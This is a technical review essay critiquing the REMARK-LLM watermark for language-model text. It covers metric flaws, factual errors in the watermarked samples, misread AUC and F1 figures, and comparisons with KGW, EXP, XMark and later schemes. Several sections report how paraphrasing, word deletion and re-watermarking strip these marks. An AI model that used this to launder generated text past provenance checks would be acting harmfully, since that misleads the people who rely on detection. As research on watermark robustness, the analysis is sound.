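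Two texts with little in common still score well above zero, so Zhang, Kishore and colleagues suggest rescaling the score to put random pairs of sentences near zero. The REMARK-LLM figures don't seem to be rescaled, since KGW's text, which is newly generated rather than rewritten, gets about 0.6 in the same tables. With 0.62 as the baseline, REMARK-LLM's 0.92 on HC3 is about four fifths of the way to the score of 1 for identical texts.

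Averaging also hides isolated errors. In an 80-token text, a single wrong token can lower R by only about 0.0125 (1/80) if its neighbours' vectors stay much the same. A wrong number usually lowers it much less, because the vectors of two numbers are alike. In *FinNuE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used the same software library as Zhang and colleagues and found that sentences reporting a 2% and a 20% rise in revenue had a BERTScore of 0.97. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) found that BERTScore did not penalise shifted dates or swapped pronouns. The average could therefore be 0.9 even if every text contained a factual error.

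### Altered facts in the published samples

Zhang and colleagues print fourteen pairs of original and watermarked texts, which they say they drew at random. The reader recovered every bit from all of them. Many of the changes are harmless, such as "a novel methodology" becoming "a novel approach". But at least six of the fourteen contain a changed fact or a phrase that no longer makes sense:

| Original | Watermarked |
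|---|---|
| a painting created in 1931, by Salvador Dalí | a painting created in 1913, by "William Dali" |
| "the Standard Model of particle physics" | "super dynamics Model of particle physics" |
| a game for "Sega's 8-bit consoles" | a game for "Sega's 16- ((bit maps" |
| "exacerbating natural disasters" | "exaggerating natural disasters" |
| "multiple layers of neurons" | "multiple layers of layers" |
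| "quotienting out by a suitable ideal" | "particle out ideal" |

Someone who asked a chatbot about the painting would get a wrong date that looks plausible. The garbled physics and mathematics are easier to notice but would make the answer useless to a student.

Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, describe the watermarked texts as readable and faithful to the meaning of the originals. In their view, the added, deleted and replaced words leave the overall quality intact and make room for longer signatures. They give the deletion of "by a suitable" in the last row of the table as a harmless example, though the surrounding phrase has lost its mathematical meaning. They also plot the texts' vectors in two dimensions and find the marked and unmarked versions close together. This adds little to BERTScore, because the vectors barely change when a year in the text is changed, so they will lie close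 together even if the year is wrong. They report no ratings by human judges, whereas Abdelnabi and Fritz ran a user study of AWT's output.

The errors follow from how REMARK-LLM is trained and how it marks a text. Its semantic loss treats all substitutes alike, so it penalises a wrong date no more than a harmless synonym given the same probabilities. AWT, whose training also penalises changes in meaning, mostly changes common words such as "of" and "had". These changes can produce bad grammar, as in "who has were in office since 2009", but they rarely alter a date or a name.

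Masking makes the problem worse. With half the tokens hidden in each round of marking, a one-token year has an even chance of being missing from the writer's input. The writer can often guess a hidden "the" or "of" from the surrounding words, but nothing else in the sentence about the painting indicates that the year was 1931. Names, numbers and technical terms are the hardest words to restore, and losing them does the most damage. The final selection is based only on the bits, so it cannot catch these mistakes. A company could copy names and numbers directly from the original after each round and have the reader check the corrected candidates, though this would probably lose some bits. Zhang and colleagues did not test such a rule.

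## Removal attacks and the comparison with token-biasing watermarks

Zhang and colleagues edited, rephrased and re-watermarked marked texts, then measured how well the marks of REMARK-LLM, KGW and AWT survived. The texts were the research abstracts that ChatGPT had reworded, and the two learned systems had trained on HC3. They call the resulting scores AUCs:

| Attack | REMARK-LLM | KGW | AWT |
|---|---|---|---|
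| Deleting random words | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Adding random words | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Rephrasing by T5 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Adding a second watermark | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

When synonyms replaced some of the words, REMARK-LLM scored 0.88 and AWT scored 0.70. REMARK-LLM is clearly more robust than AWT, but KGW beats REMARK-LLM in three of the four rows.

The exception is the second watermark, which came from another copy of REMARK-LLM, trained on Wikipedia. This attack probably rewrites the text most heavily, given how many words REMARK-LLM replaces. It would also add a second round of wrong dates and garbled terms, making the attacker's text worse.

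The other attacks were mild. The deletions and additions affected 6% of the words, or three or four in a segment of sixty, and a student who reworks an essay changes far more. In the rephrasing attack, Zhang and colleagues accepted T5's version only if its BERTScore against the marked text was above 0.85. This fits their assumption that the attacker wants usable text, but it excludes thorough rewording. REMARK-LLM's own 16-bit versions of the human abstracts average 0.84 against their originals, so most would have failed this threshold. T5 dates from 2019, and any current chatbot can rephrase a passage more freely without losing its meaning.

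### What the AUC figures measure

An AUC measures how well the detector ranks marked texts above unmarked ones. Zhang and colleagues wrongly take an AUC of 0.90 to mean that the detector classifies 90% of texts correctly.

REMARK-LLM also converts the AUC of 0.85 after rephrasing into an average z-score of 5.6 for long texts. The z-score formula gives exactly this result for a 64-bit signature with 85% of its bits correct, because 0.85 × 64 is 54.4 matching bits, 22.4 more than the 32 expected by chance, and the standard deviation is 4. The conversion therefore treats the AUC as an extraction rate, the share of signature bits recovered correctly. The AUC may actually be one, since a standard AUC program returns roughly that share if it compares the recovered bits with the true ones instead of comparing marked texts with unmarked ones.

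If 85% of the bits survive rephrasing, detection still works well on long texts, but recovering a customer number becomes much harder. Assuming independent errors, the 63-bit error-correcting code from the previous section would recover the number from about 15% of rephrased texts, compared with 98% of unedited ones. Looking for the closest match in a list of issued signatures would be more reliable, since among a million customers the chance that any wrong signature matches 54 bits or more is about 1%.

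If 0.85 is a true AUC for 8-bit segments, only about three quarters of the bits were read correctly after rephrasing. A 64-bit signature would then have an average z-score of about 3.9, and roughly half the rephrased texts would fall below the threshold of 4.

### Can an outsider spot the mark?

An attacker may also want to know whether a text carries a mark. To simulate this attack, Zhang and colleagues trained three classifiers, a small transformer and two sizes of the language model BERT, on 1,000 marked and 1,000 unmarked texts. They tested the classifiers on 500 other unmarked texts and their marked versions. All three classifiers had an accuracy of exactly 50% and an F1 score of 0, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack failed.

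F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are marked with the share of marked texts that the classifier flags. A score of 0 means that the classifier flagged none of the marked texts. Its 500 correct answers must then be the 500 unmarked texts, so it called all 1,000 texts unmarked. Random guessing would also be right half the time, but its F1 would be about 0.5.

The three classifiers gave every text the same label, so they learned nothing from their training. Their scores don't show whether the mark is hard to find or the training went wrong. Training the same classifiers on an easier task would have shown whether they could learn at all. The mark probably did leave detectable traces, given phrases like "16- ((bit maps" in the published samples. Zhang and colleagues also write that marked and unmarked texts form different patterns when plotted as vectors, and that the network that reads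 the mark relies on this difference.

REMARK-LLM also reports that the most common words occur about equally often in marked and unmarked texts. Simple word counts therefore can't reveal the watermark, but grammar or odd combinations of words still might.

In their overall comparison, Zhang and colleagues define undetectability as 1 minus F1, which gives REMARK-LLM a perfect score. If the classifiers had labeled every text as marked, they would have been no better at telling marked text from unmarked text, but their F1 would have been 0.67 and REMARK-LLM's undetectability only 0.33.

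### Is the comparison with KGW fair?

Zhang and colleagues dismiss KGW's better results under attack because its texts have a BERTScore of only about 0.6 even before the attack. They take this as evidence that KGW badly distorts the meaning.

But the score compares the original text with a new continuation, which would differ from it even without a watermark. For the short texts, Zhang and colleagues gave OPT-2.7B the first 40 tokens of a passage and had it write the next 80 with KGW's watermark. To measure the damage from the watermark, they would have to score OPT-2.7B's unmarked continuations too. If those also scored about 0.6, the watermark would have had no measurable effect on similarity.

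KGW's BERTScore is lower than EXP's, which is about 0.8, and this does count against KGW. Both methods mark new text from OPT-2.7B, and their BLEU-4 scores are equally low. The gap could come from KGW's bonus for green tokens, since EXP leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, or from a difference in prompts or settings. Scoring unmarked continuations would settle this as well.

The extraction rates are not comparable either, but it is fairer to apply KGW's test, a z-score above 4, to both systems. In an 80-token segment, REMARK-LLM would never pass with an 8-bit signature, while KGW almost always does. A 16-bit signature would need every bit correct just to reach 4, which would happen in fewer than 1% of segments at REMARK-LLM's extraction rate of 73.5%. At 640 tokens and 64 bits, almost all texts from either system would pass. KGW is therefore much better at detecting short texts, while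 REMARK-LLM can also identify a customer.

### A test by other researchers

Xu and colleagues at ByteDance made the comparison more equal by giving KGW an original text to preserve, as REMARK-LLM has. TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, paraphrased each text while KGW favoured green tokens. They did the same with EXP, which they call KTH. The texts were news articles of 128 tokens. Similarity is the closeness of two vectors that each represent a whole text.

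The table shows their results before and after three kinds of paraphrase: translation into Spanish and back, rewording by Llama-2-7B, and rewording by Pegasus, a paraphrasing model. "Caught" is the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| System | Similarity | AUC before | AUC after | Caught before | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REMARK-LLM, 4 bits | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.71–0.73 | 0% | 0% |
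| REMARK-LLM, 8 bits | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.67–0.69 | 3.7% | 1.2–1.5% |
| KGW | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 25.9% | 0–0.2% |
| EXP | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 61.4% | 31–44% |
| Xu and colleagues' own | 0.87 | 0.998 | 0.86–0.93 | 98.0% | 44–67% |

KGW and 8-bit REMARK-LLM preserve the original about equally well here, which undercuts the claim that KGW ruins the meaning. However, KGW's mark is much weaker here than in Zhang and colleagues' tests, because a paraphraser has to follow its source. It has fewer words to choose from than a model writing freely, so the bonus changes fewer of its choices.

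After paraphrasing, KGW does no better than chance. REMARK-LLM retains some of its signal, but too little to make much difference to a provider. At a 1% false-alarm rate, 8-bit REMARK-LLM catches 1.2% to 1.5% of marked texts, while random flagging would catch 1%. EXP survives paraphrasing far better than either.

The 4-bit signatures score 0% because they are too short. About 6% of unmarked texts match all four bits by chance, so even requiring a full match gives too many false alarms. With eight bits, the detector still has to require a full match, because 3.5% of unmarked texts match seven or more bits by chance. At the 69.5% extraction rate that Xu and colleagues measured, requiring a full match would catch about 5% of marked texts if errors were independent, which is close to the 3.7% in the table.

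Xu and colleagues' own system seems to have had an advantage on this measure. It carries an average of 5.57 bits per text, too few to reach 1% false alarms by counting matching bits, so its detector must have used finer information, probably a confidence score for each bit. REMARK-LLM's reader also returns numbers between 0 and 1, but the 0% result suggests that Xu and colleagues rounded these to whole bits first.

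There are other reasons to treat the REMARK-LLM rows with caution. Xu and colleagues were proposing a rival method, which they trained and tested on the same news collection. REMARK-LLM was designed for 80-token segments, but these texts had 128 tokens. The main table also appears to come from a single run of each system, since Xu and colleagues tested repeated runs in a separate experiment. If so, REMARK-LLM could not choose among its usual 25 candidates, which is one reason to expect fewer correct bits than Zhang and colleagues found. Xu and colleagues report that every system improved with repeated runs but a clear gap remained.

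The results for random word substitution are stranger, because REMARK-LLM recovered more of the watermark as more tokens were replaced. The 8-bit version recovered 56.9% of the bits with 5% of the tokens replaced, 57.8% with 10%, and 59.2% with 20%. The 4-bit version shows the same pattern, while the other systems get worse with more damage, as expected. Replacing 5% of the tokens also did more harm than paraphrasing the entire text, even though REMARK-LLM was trained on random replacements. Something may have gone wrong in this test, and if so, the fault could affect the other REMARK-LLM figures too.

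### Newer watermarks

KGW could not carry a message, but later token-biasing watermarks can. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *XMARK*, split the message into two-bit blocks and use the preceding tokens to choose which block the next token helps carry. A key divides the vocabulary into four parts, one for each possible value of the block. Every token outside the part for the actual value gets the bonus, so the reader looks for the part whose tokens appear least often. XMark makes two such divisions at once and favours only the tokens that qualify in both, which gives the reader more evidence per token.

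When Llama-2-7B continued news articles, XMark recovered 98.75% of the bits in 8-bit messages and 82.6% of those in 32-bit messages from 150 tokens. From 1,000 tokens, it recovered 93% of the bits in 64-bit messages. By the capacity formula in the previous section, the 32-bit result carries 10.7 bits of information in 150 tokens, almost the same density as REMARK-LLM's 5.9 bits in 80 tokens on HC3. XMark does this without choosing among candidates and adds almost no running time. But its accuracy depends heavily on the task. On summaries and stories, where the model had less freedom, it recovered only about 75% of the bits in 8-bit messages from 150 tokens.

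Paraphrasing defeats most of these systems. Gloaguen and colleagues used seven multi-bit watermarks, not including XMark, to embed 32-bit messages in text, then had GPT-5-mini paraphrase it. The share of correct bits fell to between 49.8% and 50.9%, which is chance level. Deleting 10% of the words left between 51% and 71% of the bits correct, and almost no message was recovered in full.

One response is to encode the bits in meaning instead of individual words. Zhai, Shang and colleagues, in *A Distortion-minimization Watermarking Framework for Large Language Models*, sort sentences by meaning into 16 groups, each standing for four bits. The language model writes several candidate sentences, and the system keeps one from the right group. A paraphrase that preserves a sentence's meaning often leaves it in the same group. Zhai and colleagues recovered whole 32-bit messages from 91% to 93% of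 unedited texts, and under severe paraphrase they report a recovery rate up to 46% higher than that of the best competing method. The method needs fairly long texts, because at their settings each sentence carries two bits of the message, so 32 bits take about 16 sentences.

Another response keeps REMARK-LLM's idea of training the networks that insert and detect the watermark together, but adds the watermark while the text is being generated. *An End-to-End Model for Logits-Based Large Language Models Watermarking* (Wong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to select which tokens to favour at each step, and a second one to detect the result. During training, a language model rewrites the marked text before it reaches the detector. Wong and colleagues found that this protects against unfamiliar edits much better than training with randomly dropped and added tokens, which is close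 to what REMARK-LLM does. Their watermark is zero-bit, so unlike REMARK-LLM's, it can't carry a signature.

For watermarking existing text, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues at Meta (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, favour having an ordinary language model rephrase the text while a generation-time watermark guides its choice of words. They call pairs of models trained to write and read a watermark "not effective", citing low capacity, unreliable detection and edits that are easy to reverse, but their only example is AWT. They list REMARK-LLM among earlier systems but did not test it, and the strong results of Xu and colleagues' trained system count against such a broad conclusion.

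Token-biasing watermarks have a practical advantage over REMARK-LLM because their detector needs no training and its false alarm rate can be calculated with a known formula. Fernandez and colleagues checked that rate on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents, whereas for REMARK-LLM, Zhang and colleagues published only an average match for unmarked text.

Fernandez and colleagues found that rephrasing with a larger model preserves the text better but leaves a weaker mark, because larger models concentrate probability on fewer choices for each word. This conflict between the mark and the meaning is sharpest in program code, where tests show whether the rewritten version still works. With the sampling temperature raised to 1.4 to strengthen the mark, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters kept 90% of the programs working, but the detector identified none of them at a false alarm rate of one in a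 thousand. The 8-billion-parameter version kept 71% working, and the detector identified 29% of those.

Prose also gets worse. Fernandez and colleagues present a watermarked passage from *A Christmas Carol* as an example of preserved tone and content. In it, Scrooge's "more of gravy than of grave" becomes "more of gristle than of flesh", and the crumb of cheese is missing from his list of things that might have caused the ghost.
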